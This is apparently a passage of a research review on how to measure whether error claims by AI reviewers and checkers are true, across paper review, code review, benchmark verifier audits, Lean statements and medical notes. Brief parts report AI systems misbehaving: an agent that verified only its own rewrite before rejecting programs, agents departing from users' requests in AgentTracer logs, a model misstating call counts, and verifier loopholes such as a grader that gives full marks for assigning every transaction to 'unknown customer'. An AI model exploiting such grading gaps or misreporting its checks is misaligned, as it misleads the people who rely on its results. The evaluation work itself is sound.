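The judges and the checker often disagreed about severity. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker marked 76 as substantive and the judges marked 86, but only 62 mistakes got that label from both. The judges also disagreed among themselves, and Bianchi and colleagues advise caution about the exact number of substantive mistakes.

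The checker also proposed 207 corrections, and the judges accepted 157 of them (75.8%). It proposed none for another 33 confirmed mistakes, so it correctly fixed 65% of the 240 mistakes in this part of the study.

To measure recall, the researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60.0% of them on average over three runs. It did best on mathematical errors (66.7%) and worst on wrong cross-references (53.8%).

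### Judging a claim after reading it

The 83.2% comes from a favourable setting. Bianchi and colleagues judged the claims themselves, and they had the necessary expertise but also an interest in the result. They started from the checker's claim and its explanation. A judge who has just read a confident argument that a formula is wrong may look for reasons to agree, which psychologists call anchoring.

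Experiments on other tasks suggest the concern is reasonable. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected tables of emissions data that an AI system had filled in. Those with a favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected, while those with a negative view changed more correct entries but were more accurate overall. More than half of the participants skipped the questions about attitudes, which weakens this comparison. The accuracy of the first three tables did not affect how people treated the next seven.

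*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers anchored on an AI model's suggestions when labelling deliberately ambiguous material. It leaves open whether specialists would be less affected.

Mathematical claims are different because a judge can check them by working through the algebra. The judge who built a counterexample to the graph theorem was clearly not just accepting the checker's argument. Anchoring is likely to matter more for claims that take too long to verify fully, and for questions of judgement such as whether a paper's evidence is adequate. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study faced many such questions, and they too read each criticism before judging it.

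An evaluator can measure how often judges accept false claims by mixing in claims known to be false, written in the same confident style as the rest. The share of these that the judges reject is their specificity, which the evaluator can use to correct the measured rate.

### What the count of errors per paper means

The average of 4.66 mistakes per paper includes false claims. If 83.2% of the claims are real, the checker found about 3.9 real mistakes per paper. If it also missed 40% of the mistakes present, the true average would be about 6.5. Bianchi and colleagues call their count conservative because the checker misses some mistakes, but they don't mention that false claims inflate it. The count is too low only if precision is higher than recall.

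Precision across all the papers may differ from 83.2%. The researchers drew the 60 papers only from the roughly 27% in which the checker had flagged a potentially substantive mistake, and nobody checked the claims about the other 73%. Those claims might mostly concern small slips that are easy to confirm, which would raise overall precision, or they might mostly be doubtful, which would lower it.

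The table shows how much this could matter if the 60 papers are representative of the 27% and the checker finds 60% of natural mistakes.

| Precision in the unchecked 73% | Overall precision | Real mistakes found per paper | Estimated mistakes per paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 83% | 83% | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 67% | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 60% | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.5 | 4.1 |

The published count would be too high only if precision in the unchecked papers fell below about 50%. That seems unlikely for claims of this kind, so Bianchi and colleagues are probably right that the count is conservative. The assumption about recall is less certain, because planted errors are often easier to find than natural ones. If the checker finds fewer than 60% of natural errors, the true numbers are higher than those in the last column.

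The average number of mistakes flagged per paper at NeurIPS, one of the three venues, rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Attributing the whole increase to real mistakes assumes that precision stayed the same. Some of the increase could be false claims if newer papers are harder to convert to text or contain more unusual notation. Bianchi and colleagues still found a rise when they analyzed only the first ten pages of each paper, so longer appendices do not fully explain it. Checking a random sample of claims from each year would show whether precision had changed.

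### Useful reviews and true ones

Asking authors what they thought of a review costs much less than paying specialists to check it. The AAAI conference gave an AI review to every paper in the main track's full review phase, then surveyed authors and committee members. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,834 responses, about a third of them on AI reviews. Of those who answered about AI reviews, 53.9% found them useful and 20.2% did not.

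Respondents also rated AI and human reviews on nine qualities, using a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better on six, with the largest lead, 0.67 points, for identifying technical errors. They did worse on the three that come closest to measuring false and trivial claims:

- overemphasising minor issues (worse by 0.38)
- making technical errors (worse by 0.22)
- giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (worse by 0.11)

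The survey can't show what share of the claims were false, because someone who agrees that a review "made technical errors" may have one error in mind or ten.

The respondents may not be typical either. Authors returned 575 responses about AI reviews, at most one for every 40 papers, and Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people chose whether to take part. Everyone also knew which reviews came from AI.

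Biswas and colleagues did check the AI reviews' citations directly. They ran the 1,356 citations in 100 reviews through a tool that detects invented references, then inspected the ten it flagged. The only fault they found was a real paper listed under the wrong venue. The AI reviews therefore rarely invented sources, but a criticism that cites a real paper can still be wrong.

The difference between useful and true is clearest in surveys of authors who tried PAT before submitting to two conferences in 2026, STOC (theoretical computer science) and ICML (machine learning). Jayaram and colleagues asked about both:

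| Answer | STOC (124 authors) | ICML (733 authors) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Mostly or all grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Found a gap in the theory that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |

If the same authors answered both of the first two questions, at least 37% of the STOC group and 26% of the ICML group found the feedback helpful but did not consider it mostly factual. One author described a simple bug that had gone unnoticed for months and took seven or eight pages of new material to repair. Finding such a bug could easily be worth the time spent dismissing several false claims. Authors also reported that PAT sometimes declared a correct proof wrong.

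Jayaram and colleagues regard the middle row as a strong positive result because more than half of the authors called the feedback mostly or entirely factual. But these are percentages of authors, not of claims. An author could call a review "mostly grounded" whether 60% or 95% of its claims were true, so the row can't be compared with the 86.2% from Kim and colleagues or the 83.2% from Bianchi and colleagues.

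A survey could produce a comparable figure by asking authors to mark each claim about their papers as true or false. Authors know their papers better than any outside expert, and many would check the claims anyway while revising. But they have a reason to reject criticism, particularly when a conference is about to decide on the paper, so an independent specialist would still need to check a sample of their answers.

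## Checking claims by running code, and what happens when the reference is wrong

When a reviewer claims that a program has an error, anyone who can run the program can check whether it fails as described, without relying on an expert's opinion.

### Turning a claim into a test

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) describes a function that should find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Claude Haiku rejected it, explaining that when the function is given 35 and 21, it calls itself with 14 and 21, then repeats that call endlessly.

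Testing a claim like this takes four steps:

1. State the predicted failure. "The recursion is wrong" is too vague to test. "Given 35 and 21, the function never returns 7" is specific enough.
2. Build an input that should trigger the failure. Here the numbers 35 and 21 are enough.
3. Run the original program, unchanged, on that input.
4. Check that it fails for the stated reason. A crash alone is weak evidence, since a missing file or a misspelt name would also cause one. Printing the arguments of each call would show whether 14 and 21 really repeat.

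Running the same input on a corrected program is a useful control. Haiku's fix moved the remainder to the second argument, and the edited function returned 7.

The control can't replace the test, though. Farrag also had OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, review 300 programs with permission to run code. The agent used commands in 171 reviews. In 168 of those, it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix, which can't show whether the original was broken. It ran the original in one review. All 171 reviews ended in a rejection, and the agent rejected 18% of the programs labelled correct.

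### What a failed reproduction means

If the function returns 7 for 35 and 21, the specific claim is false. The broader claim that the function fails on some inputs could still be true, and no finite number of successful runs would disprove it.

Many attempts to check a claim by running code don't settle even that specific claim. The test may need data or software that the evaluator doesn't have, or the failure may occur only sometimes. Running a known correct solution first helps, because if it fails, the problem may lie in the evaluator's setup.

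A test can also be too narrow. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) has a coding agent revise a program according to an AI reviewer's comment, then runs a test based on a human reviewer's comment. In one case, the test required a particular type of text field, but the AI reviewer had suggested raising the existing field's maximum length. The revised program failed the test because it used a different fix, so the failure doesn't show that the AI reviewer was wrong about the problem.

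Successful reproductions can also mislead, because they show what a program does and not whether it should do it. *Veritas* altered correct solutions to tasks from two benchmarks, for example by cutting short the script or corrupting an output file. The benchmarks' official tests accepted 90 of the 279 altered versions. Its manual review found that only 15 of these acceptances revealed a real gap in the tests. The other 75 had also looked like faults in the tests, but those altered versions still met every requirement of the task.

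### An audit of benchmark verifiers

The largest part of the *Veritas* audit, published in November 2026, covered the programs that grade 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, about 43,000 lines of code. An AI auditor read each program and listed the points at which it decides between right and wrong. For each one, it wrote a wrong solution that falls just short and a correct solution that differs from the reference. From reading the code, it also reported the 723 findings mentioned earlier, which then faced four checks:

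| Check | Requirement | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location | The cited lines exist and contain the code described | 715 of 723 passed |
| Refutation | A second AI system, given only the finding and the code, can't cast doubt on it | 158 of 723 passed |
| Execution | A concrete solution gets the predicted score from the real grading program | Of 70 tried, 36 confirmed, 2 refuted, 32 unsettled |
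| Control | The auditor reports nothing on a correct program and finds a planted defect in another | Passed both |

The first three checks apply to the findings and the last to the auditor. The auditor raised no false alarm on the control, which is reassuring, but the control was only one clean program, so the 95% Wilson interval for the false alarm rate runs from 0% to 79%. On the real grading programs, the auditor reported almost nine defects per program.

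Some findings would matter a lot to anyone training a model on these tasks. One grading program compares five totals but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to, so a solution that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer" gets full marks. Another searches an analysis script for five text patterns without running it, so it passes a solution that replaces the survival times with random numbers.

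The number of tasks counted as faulty depends heavily on the evidence required. Running code confirmed at least one defect in 27 of the 82 tasks. The count rises to 62 if it includes findings that survived refutation but were never checked by running code.

The researchers conclude that the auditor "errs toward severity, not fabrication", because the second AI system objected mostly to exaggeration or intended behaviour. The execution results are consistent with this, since running code refuted only two findings. But the researchers ran code only for findings that had already survived refutation. The reasons for rejecting the other 565 come from an AI system, and only the benchmark's designers can say for certain what they intended.

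### An audit of formalised mathematics

Some mathematicians write theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check their proofs. This check doesn't show whether the Lean statement means the same as the original theorem, or whether the original was true.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) looks for such problems by calculation. When a Lean statement contains an equation, the checker picks values for which the equation should hold, calculates both sides, and flags the statement if the two sides differ. Experts then review the flags.

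RLM25 is a dataset of 617 statements from six research projects, all presumed correct. The numerical check flagged 12. Mei and Douglas report that 8 had real defects, although their table lists only 7. The other 4 were false alarms. They arose because the checker links each Lean term to a numerical function in order to calculate, and some of those links were wrong for these projects.

A setup error of this kind can cause many false alarms at once, but correcting the link removes them all. On another dataset, Beyond Compilation, the check flagged 41 statements that had been labelled correct, and the experts found real defects in all 41.

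In most of the 41, the original mathematics was wrong and the Lean version had copied it faithfully. One statement claims that for a certain kind of function f, a single constant C satisfies

|1 − Σ f⁽ᵏ⁾(0)zᵏ / (k! f(0))| ≤ C|z|ᵐ⁺¹

for every m and every z with |z| ≤ 1, where the sum runs from k = 0 to m. The function eᶻ is a counterexample. When m = 1, the left side is |1 − (1 + z)|, or |z|, so C would have to be at least 1/|z|. No constant is large enough, because 1/|z| grows without limit as z approaches zero. Every AI judge in the study accepted the statement.

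The numerical check is much narrower than an AI review, which can consider any statement. On RLM25, the AI review flagged 367 statements, of which 205 had real defects and 143 were false alarms. The numerical check found at most 8 defects, and adding it to the AI review didn't increase the total. Its success rate, 8 of 12, is also too uncertain to show that it is more reliable than the AI review. The difference was clearer on Beyond Compilation, where the AI review raised 25 false alarms among statements labelled correct and the numerical check raised none.

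A statement that passes the numerical check can still be wrong. If an equation fails only at a few isolated points, the checker will miss the error unless it tests one of them.

### When the label is wrong

So far, the evaluator has had to decide whether a claim is real. Many studies skip this step by comparing claims with existing labels, which works only if the labels are right.

Farrag tried to repeat a study by Jin and Chen, which had found that AI models reject more correct programs when asked to explain and fix the errors they report. The original study's programs came with tests meant to confirm their labels. For one of its three benchmarks, the published code defined the tests but never ran them, so all 533 programs labelled correct passed, as did 252 labelled faulty. When Farrag ran the tests properly, 507 of the programs labelled correct passed and none of those labelled faulty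 did.

After removing programs whose labels failed stronger tests, Farrag had six models review 424 programs labelled correct and 612 labelled faulty. The models rejected 10.6% of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. They rejected about 99% of the faulty programs either way.

Some of the remaining labels were still wrong. Farrag examined the 135 supposedly correct programs that at least one model had rejected when asked for an explanation and a fix:

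| Result | Programs |
| --- | --- |
| Defective, as earlier checks had already shown | 38 |
| Defective, newly discovered | 39 |
| Requirement ambiguous | 29 |
| No defect found | 23 |
| Earlier classification kept | 6 |

More than half of the programs that the models had "wrongly" rejected were therefore defective. In 29 of the 39 new cases, a model had identified the defect. In the other ten, the models seem to have rejected the program for some other reason, so correcting the labels would give them credit for defects they hadn't identified.

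One benchmark task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the supposedly correct program returns 6, but 6! is 720, which isn't divisible by 7. The task's own example is also wrong, because it gives 4 for an input of 5, and 4! is 24, which isn't divisible by 5.

In 82 of the rejections, the model's proposed fix and the original, supposedly correct program gave different results on a generated input. The requirement allowed that input in 64 of these cases. It supported the fix's result in 57 of the 64 and the original program's in only 2.

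Correcting the labels changed the results substantially, although the models' answers stayed the same:

| With an explanation and a fix | Before correction | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct programs rejected | 16.0% | 5.9% |
| Share of rejections that are wrong, at 10% prevalence | 59.2% | 34.7% |
| Share of rejections that are wrong, at 30% prevalence | 27.3% | 12.1% |

At 10% prevalence, the projected veridicality rate rises from 41% to 65%. Part of this rise depends on how strictly one reads the requirements, because some of the defects appear only at numeric limits, such as integers too large for the program to store. If programs with only such defects count as correct, the models rejected 8.7% of correct programs, and about 44% of rejections at 10% prevalence would be wrong.

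The corrected figures may also be slightly too favourable, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs the models had rejected. Defective programs that every model accepted would mostly have gone unnoticed. Farrag therefore keeps the uncorrected labels for the main analysis.

Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTracer*, ran into the same problem with logs of AI agents' actions. Their tool traces attacks in which text on a web page or in an email tricks an agent into doing something its user didn't ask for. To count false alarms, they ran part of the tool on 100 logs without such attacks. It flagged 38 of 394 steps as departures from the user's request.

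Yao and colleagues reviewed the tool's 38 flags in logs without an attack by hand and found that in 25 cases the agent really had departed from the request by itself. The other 13 flags were false alarms, which is 3.5% of the 369 legitimate steps. If the researchers had assumed that logs without an attack contain no departures, they would have counted all 38 flags as false, for a false alarm rate of 9.6%. They don't report checking the 356 steps that the tool didn't flag, so we can't tell from the study how many departures the tool missed.

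### When the reference is incomplete

An accurate list of known errors can still leave out most of the errors present. A claim that isn't on the list is *unmatched*, and someone has to check it before calling it false. The scientists' ratings of AI paper reviews showed that criticisms no human reviewer made can be correct about as often as criticisms a human reviewer also made.

Some evaluators count unmatched claims as false anyway. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) scores AI reviewers against 150 errors planted in 30 documents, and acknowledges that it counts a correct report of an error that was already there as a false positive. As in other tests with planted errors, the resulting "precision" is at best a lower bound on the veridicality rate.

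Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *AACR-Bench* how incomplete a list based on human comments can be. They began with 391 issues that human reviewers had raised about 200 proposed code changes. Eighty software engineers then judged 2,145 comments written by AI models, with at least two engineers on each comment. This added 1,114 issues, nearly three times the original number. A benchmark based only on the human comments would have counted all of these as false.

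Even the longer list is far from complete. GPT-5.2, reviewing the changes without additional context, found 47% of the 1,505 listed issues with a precision of 7%. That works out to about 10,000 comments, several times as many as the engineers checked to build the list. Many of the unmatched comments may well be wrong or trivial, but nobody has judged most of them. All five models tested had also contributed comments to the list, so it could disadvantage a new model with different strengths.

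Evaluators have found several ways around this problem:

- *SWE-PRBench* (2026) sorts comments into three groups. A "confirmed" comment matches a human one, a "plausible" comment is factually correct but unmatched, and a "fabricated" comment makes a false statement or describes a bug that doesn't exist.
- Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, report two separate measures, because each of their code changes has only one known defect. Google's Gemini Code Assist found that defect in 8.1% of cases, but AI judges considered 78.0% of its comments useful.
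- Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, report only the share of known issues that AI reviewers found. They leave the other AI comments unscored.

The "useful" comments in *CR-Bench-v2* include style suggestions, so the 78.0% isn't a veridicality rate either. Still, it shows how misleading it would be to call more than 90% of the tool's comments false just because they didn't mention the one known defect.

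References can go out of date too. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which a human reviewer had confirmed that Java 21 was the latest version with long-term support. Two AI reviewers later said it was Java 25, which the researchers call a fabrication. But Java 25 became a long-term-support version in September 2025, before the researchers ran the AI reviewers. The claim was therefore correct when the AI reviewers made it, although it would have been wrong at the time of the original review.

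### Errors in well-known benchmarks

Benchmarks that test what AI models can do have the same weaknesses, and correcting them can change the results substantially. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written and vetted by experts. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), an update on June 12, 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the update corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

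In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physics experts examined 152 cases in which three public benchmarks appeared to show a model making a mistake. They attributed 148 of the cases to the benchmark or its grading program and four to the model. Excluding flawed questions and correcting the grading raised the models' average scores by 46 points. These cases were all apparent failures, so they don't show how often the same benchmarks accepted wrong answers.

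Some reports of benchmark errors are themselves wrong. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) tested such reports on a benchmark that asks models to turn questions into database queries. An AI audit had flagged some of the reference queries as wrong, and experts judged the same questions without knowing the audit's conclusions or any model's answers. They confirmed 91.2% of the flags that two AI passes had both made with confidence, but only 27.6% of those on which the passes had merely agreed. Without the experts' check, the weaker flags would have made the benchmark look considerably worse than it was.

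The experts worked in the same laboratory as the researchers and knew what the study was meant to test, so they weren't fully independent. They had also seen examples of the types of error the AI audit reported.

AI audits can miss errors too. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), two AI judges looked for wrong labels in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images. A human annotator also checked part of the collection, without seeing the existing labels. The judges missed about a third of the wrong labels the annotator found.

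### Re-examining disputed cases fairly

When a reviewer and a reference disagree, rechecking only the reviewer's apparent false alarms can show that some of them are real errors, but it can't reveal errors that the reviewer missed.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items labelled faulty and 1,000 labelled error-free. A reviewer flags 950 of the first group and 100 of the second. Experts recheck the 100 apparent false alarms and find that 40 of the items are faulty. They then check a random sample of the 900 others in the second group and find that a tenth of the sample is faulty. This suggests that the benchmark and the reviewer both missed about 90 faulty items.

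| | Original labels | False alarms rechecked | Accepted items sampled too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veridicality rate | 90% | 94% | 94% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 6% | 7% |
| Recall | 95% | 95% | 88% |

Rechecking only the false alarms leaves most of the missed errors uncounted, so recall appears seven points too high. The veridicality rate doesn't depend on items the reviewer accepted, but it can still be too high if nobody rechecks the flags that agreed with the reference. If 38 of the 950 items labelled faulty and flagged by the reviewer are fine, the rate falls back to 91%. Farrag found four programs that met their requirements but were labelled faulty in the benchmark.

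A fairer procedure has six steps:

1. Before looking at any cases, write down what counts as an error and how to treat ambiguous ones. Base this on the original requirement, since the reference answer is what's in dispute.
2. Choose cases from all four groups: flagged and accepted items, each with "faulty" and "error-free" labels. Check every disagreement if possible, and random samples of the rest. When comparing several reviewers, include the disagreements of all of them.
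3. Shuffle the cases and remove the reviewer's name and verdict, so that the people judging them can't tell which group a case came from.
4. Ask the judges to reach their own answer first. Then show them the claim and the reference's reasoning in the same format, without saying which is which, and let them reconsider.
5. Run a concrete test wherever one is possible, and allow judges to answer "can't tell".
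6. Apply the corrected labels to every reviewer, adjust for how many cases came from each group, and publish the results with both the old and the new labels.

*From Small to Large* (2026) used several of these steps to check the answers to 612 medical exam questions. These were 445 questions on which leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve models got wrong, and 60 drawn at random from those that all twelve got right. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the shuffled questions without seeing the models' answers, and chose its own answer before rating the official one. It flagged 136 questions, and a further review upheld 125 of the flags.

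Removing those 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points but barely changed their ranking. The main weakness is that the judge was an AI model, which could share misconceptions with the models being tested. The researchers have released the flagged questions so clinicians can check them.

The "can't tell" option in the fifth step matters because some disputes have no clear answer. *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026) asked experts to judge 24 reported mismatches between programs and their documentation. The majority called 15 genuine and 7 false, and 2 were tied. On seven findings about things like which fields a user can edit, 34 of 35 votes were for "genuine". On ten findings about screens and navigation, the experts cast 24 votes for "genuine", 24 for "false" and two for neither. Forcing a verdict on each of those ten would produce a definite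 rate, but another group of experts could easily produce a different one.

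## Using AI models to check reported errors

When AI reviewers produce thousands of error claims, people can't check them all. Fox and colleagues collected 5,898 suspected errors in medical notes. At nine and a half minutes each, the average for the scientists who judged reviews of *Nature* papers, one person would have needed more than 900 hours to check them. AI models found and checked them for about $530.

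An AI checker can reject a report of a real error, and then nobody fixes the error and the reviewer gets no credit for finding it. It can also accept a false report, which may lead someone to "correct" sound work. These mistakes push the measured veridicality rate in opposite directions, so a checker that makes many of both can still produce a plausible rate.

### Checking medical answers against guidelines

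In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, people examined every flag an AI checker raised. The researchers prepared 160 questions about four European guidelines on heart disease, and GPT-5.4 answered each one from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into single statements. For each general statement about the guidelines, it read five retrieved guideline passages and decided whether they supported the statement, contradicted it (an error claim) or did neither.

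The researchers tried four ways of searching the guidelines and ran each one three times, which produced the 606 flags mentioned earlier. They sorted these by hand and grouped repeated flags on the same statement into 160 audit rows:

| Result | Flags | Audit rows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True hallucination | 284 (47%) | 59 (37%) |
| Checker error | 235 (39%) | 75 (47%) |
| Correct according to another source | 50 (8%) | 18 (11%) |
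| Follows a different version of the guideline | 37 (6%) | 8 (5%) |
| Total | 606 | 160 |

The true share is higher when counted by flag than by statement because real errors drew an average of 4.8 flags each, compared with 3.1 for statements that the checker had misjudged. Someone who reads each disputed statement once should expect the lower, per-statement figure. The last class is debatable, since a doctor who needs the current guideline might well call an outdated threshold an error. Counting those flags as real raises the share from 47% to 53%.

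The sorting may have counted too many of the checker's reports as wrong. A practising internist reviewed the 62 rows provisionally classed as true hallucinations and moved three to another class. The study describes no expert review of the rows classed as checker errors, so the internist could only lower the number of true hallucinations.

GPT-5.4, used as a second AI judge, reviewed the same flags using the same passages and also found a contradiction in 113 of the 235 flags classed as checker errors. The two models may have made the same mistake, or the researchers may have misjudged some of these flags. If all 113 were real errors, which is unlikely, the share of true flags would be 66%.

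### Does agreement make a flag more reliable?

A flag was more likely to be right when the checker raised it with all four search methods:

| Search methods that led to a flag | Audit rows | True hallucinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 26% |
| 2 | 35 | 23% |
| 3 | 20 | 35% |
| 4 | 55 | 56% |

Agreement across the four methods is weaker evidence than agreement among four reviewers would be, because the same model made every decision and only the retrieved passages differed. Of the 55 statements flagged with all four methods, 18 were checker errors. Keeping only those 55 would also have discarded 28 of the 59 true hallucinations.

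Using GPT-5.4 as a filter would have helped somewhat. It agreed with 383 of the 606 flags, and 234 of those 383 were true hallucinations, so keeping only the flags it agreed with would have raised the share that were correct from 47% to 61%. It would also have removed 50 correct flags.

GPT-5.4 rewrote every statement the checker flagged. This corrected 38 of the 59 true hallucinations, but 15 of the 75 statements flagged by mistake ended up wrong.

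### Errors that the checker accepted

To find out what the checker had missed, the internist judged 100 accepted statements without seeing any model's verdict. These came from a sample of 300 that GPT-5.4 had also judged. The internist reviewed all 11 statements that GPT-5.4 disputed and 89 chosen at random from the other 289. Three of the 11 were wrong, as were two of the 89. Weighting each group by its share of the sample gives

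(11/300) × 27.3% + (289/300) × 2.2% = 3.2%

with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. The errors were small. In one, the answer gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170.

The checker accepted 14,274 statements, and the researchers estimate that 3.2% of them, or about 452, were wrong. It flagged 284 true hallucinations. On these figures, it caught only about 39% of the errors. The 3.2% estimate is based on five mistakes one doctor found, and its interval is consistent with a catch rate anywhere from 23% to 75%.

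### A census of AI-written medical notes

Fox and colleagues used a much stricter checker. They ran 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which produced 565 notes. Claude Opus 5 searched each note twelve times, mostly for one type of error at a time, and reported 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 of them important enough to check.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then read the full note and transcript and tried to refute each suspected error, with instructions to reject it if there was any defensible reason to do so. GPT-5.4 decided the 812 cases on which they disagreed. This left 618 suspected errors, and 31% of the notes contained at least one.

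Two doctors checked samples of the surviving findings, mixed with some rejected ones and unlabeled. One doctor, who was also an author, upheld 20 of the 21 surviving findings (95%, with an interval of 77% to 99%). The other, from outside the study, upheld all 12 (with an interval of 76% to 100%).

Few of the surviving findings therefore seem to be false, but the same doctors also judged all 13 of the rejected findings genuine. In total, they called 45 of 46 items real. The panel may have rejected many real errors, or the doctors may have tended to agree with any error they were shown. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish between these explanations with their check.

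The first explanation is plausible given the instructions. The 13 came from 1,697 findings that the panel rated important but still rejected. If at least half of those 1,697 were genuine, the panel rejected more genuine findings than it kept.

Strict checking also changed which types of error appear in the results. The panel upheld 32% of suspected errors in doses and other measured values, which a model can check by comparing two numbers, but only 6% of suspected omissions. Fox and colleagues had a model re-examine 40 rejected omissions. The panel had rejected ten of them because the supposedly missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A doctor might still call it an error if, for example, an allergy is missing from the allergy section.

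AI models also have trouble noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues report results from a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which tested AI judges on notes with a known fact removed. The judges scored 0.50 to 0.63 at telling these notes from complete ones, where 0.5 is chance. They scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the notes instead contained added or altered content.

Listing every fact in the consultation and looking for each one in the note worked better, but it caught only 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A low count of confirmed omissions may therefore reflect a weak checker more than good notes.

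### When doctors and an automated reviewer disagree

Fox and colleagues also cite a study by Bergman and colleagues, who work for the maker of an AI scribe. In that study, doctors working without help found errors in 6.2% of the AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes.

The doctors' figure of 6.2% may be too low, because someone comparing a long transcript with a note can easily overlook a wrong dose or a missing symptom. If it is correct, about three-quarters of the automated reviewer's flags were false. The automated reviewer may also have flagged reasonable summaries as errors, which would make its figure of 24.4% too high. If half of the notes it flagged contained no real error, as with the flags in the cardiology study, the rate would be about 12%, twice what the doctors found.

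To settle the question, doctors would have to judge each disputed error, along with a sample of notes that neither side had flagged. Even then, they might not agree. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in medical notes were genuine, and their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1, was only 0.24.

### Checkers that repeat what they are told

A checker often sees more than the original work, such as the first reviewer's conclusion or a prompt that assumes there is an error. *Audit Without Verification* tests both situations in a simulated supply chain. Each of six AI agents handles one step, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop, and files a report. Half of the cases contain one defect, such as a missing record or a quantity that contradicts earlier figures. A separate model, Qwen3-30B in the main tests, then audits the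 reports.

The auditor claimed no defect in 7,996 clean cases where the agents had reported nothing, but it often repeated an agent's false alarm. After a false alarm, it blamed an innocent party in 34.4% of clean cases with GPT-4.1 Mini agents and 62.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. Its prompt in these tests was neutral and said there might be no defect.

The 7,996 correct verdicts are weaker evidence of the auditor's accuracy than they appear to be. The auditor reported a defect in only about 40% of the cases that had one, so it may have reported no defect whenever the agents reported none.

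An earlier version of the prompt told the auditor that someone had introduced a defect. With this prompt, the auditor endorsed a defect in 62.3% or 83.3% of clean cases where the agents had reported nothing, depending on which model the agents used. The researcher calls this compliance rather than fabrication, which is fair, since the prompt contained the false claim. But an evaluator who asks a checker to "explain the error in this passage" would also be presupposing an error. When there was a defect, the auditor working with GPT-4.1 Mini agents identified the step where it entered 26.0% of the time under the leading prompt, compared with 38.2% under the neutral prompt.

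The researcher also tested what happens when the auditor can't see the agents' conclusions. Each report of a problem included a short clause naming the step where the agent thought the defect had entered. Deleting that clause, and nothing else, changed how often the auditor found the right step in cases with GPT-4.1 Mini agents:

| Agents' suggestions | With the clause | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
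| None named the right step | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| At least one named the right step | 70.5% | 55.7% |

Hiding the clause gains 41 points when the agents are wrong and loses 15 when one of them is right, so it helps overall if the agents are wrong more than about 26% of the time. These agents were wrong in about 60% of cases. With stronger auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, hiding wrong suggestions also helped, by 8.5 to 39 points. In a second simulation, about software delivery, it helped even more and had no clear downside.

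These figures are about locating a defect, and the effect on deciding whether a defect exists could differ. Still, an evaluator has good reason to let a checker examine the material before it reads the first reviewer's reasoning.

### People who checked the AI's verdicts

*Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) reports much better agreement between people and AI checkers. Leith examined what Claude told the user while writing all 21,000 lines of a program. Two AI models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each judged about 3,900 of these statements. Both could search the code, run it and read the session records.

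This gave them firm evidence for many verdicts. In one case, Claude told the user that four functions were "called millions of times", but it had counted the calls half a minute earlier, and the highest count was 296,681.

A researcher then checked 200 verdicts that had found a problem and 200 that had not:

| Type of statement | Accuracy according to Claude | Human agreement with the AI verdicts |
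| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple fact | 94.3% | 98.2% |
| How existing code works | 91.1% | 98.0% |
| Cause of a problem | 89.3% | 96.6% |
| Proposed fix | 79.4% | 93.3% |

The AI checkers probably did well here because they could answer most questions from the code and its later history. Proposed fixes are harder to judge, partly because a user may decline a good fix for other reasons. Claude's figure is 79.4% when such refusals count against the proposal and 93.4% when they are left out.

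The accuracy figures could be off by more than two points even with 98% agreement. Leith calculates that applying the researcher's corrections would lower the accuracy for explanations of code by only 0.48 points, or two statements out of 418, so the calculation seems to change only the verdicts that the researcher checked.

If both were among the roughly 50 clean verdicts in that category, the same rate across all 381 clean verdicts would mean about 15 missed errors, and accuracy would fall from 91.1% to about 87.5%. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but corrections from a sample need to be scaled up to the full set. Leith also doesn't say whether the researcher saw the AI's verdict before judging, and the results come from one project.

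People disagreed with the AI checker more often in an earlier test. In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) had GPT-4 check AI-written research summaries, sentence by sentence, against the abstracts they cited. They inspected about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts and agreed with all of the "supported" verdicts but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones.

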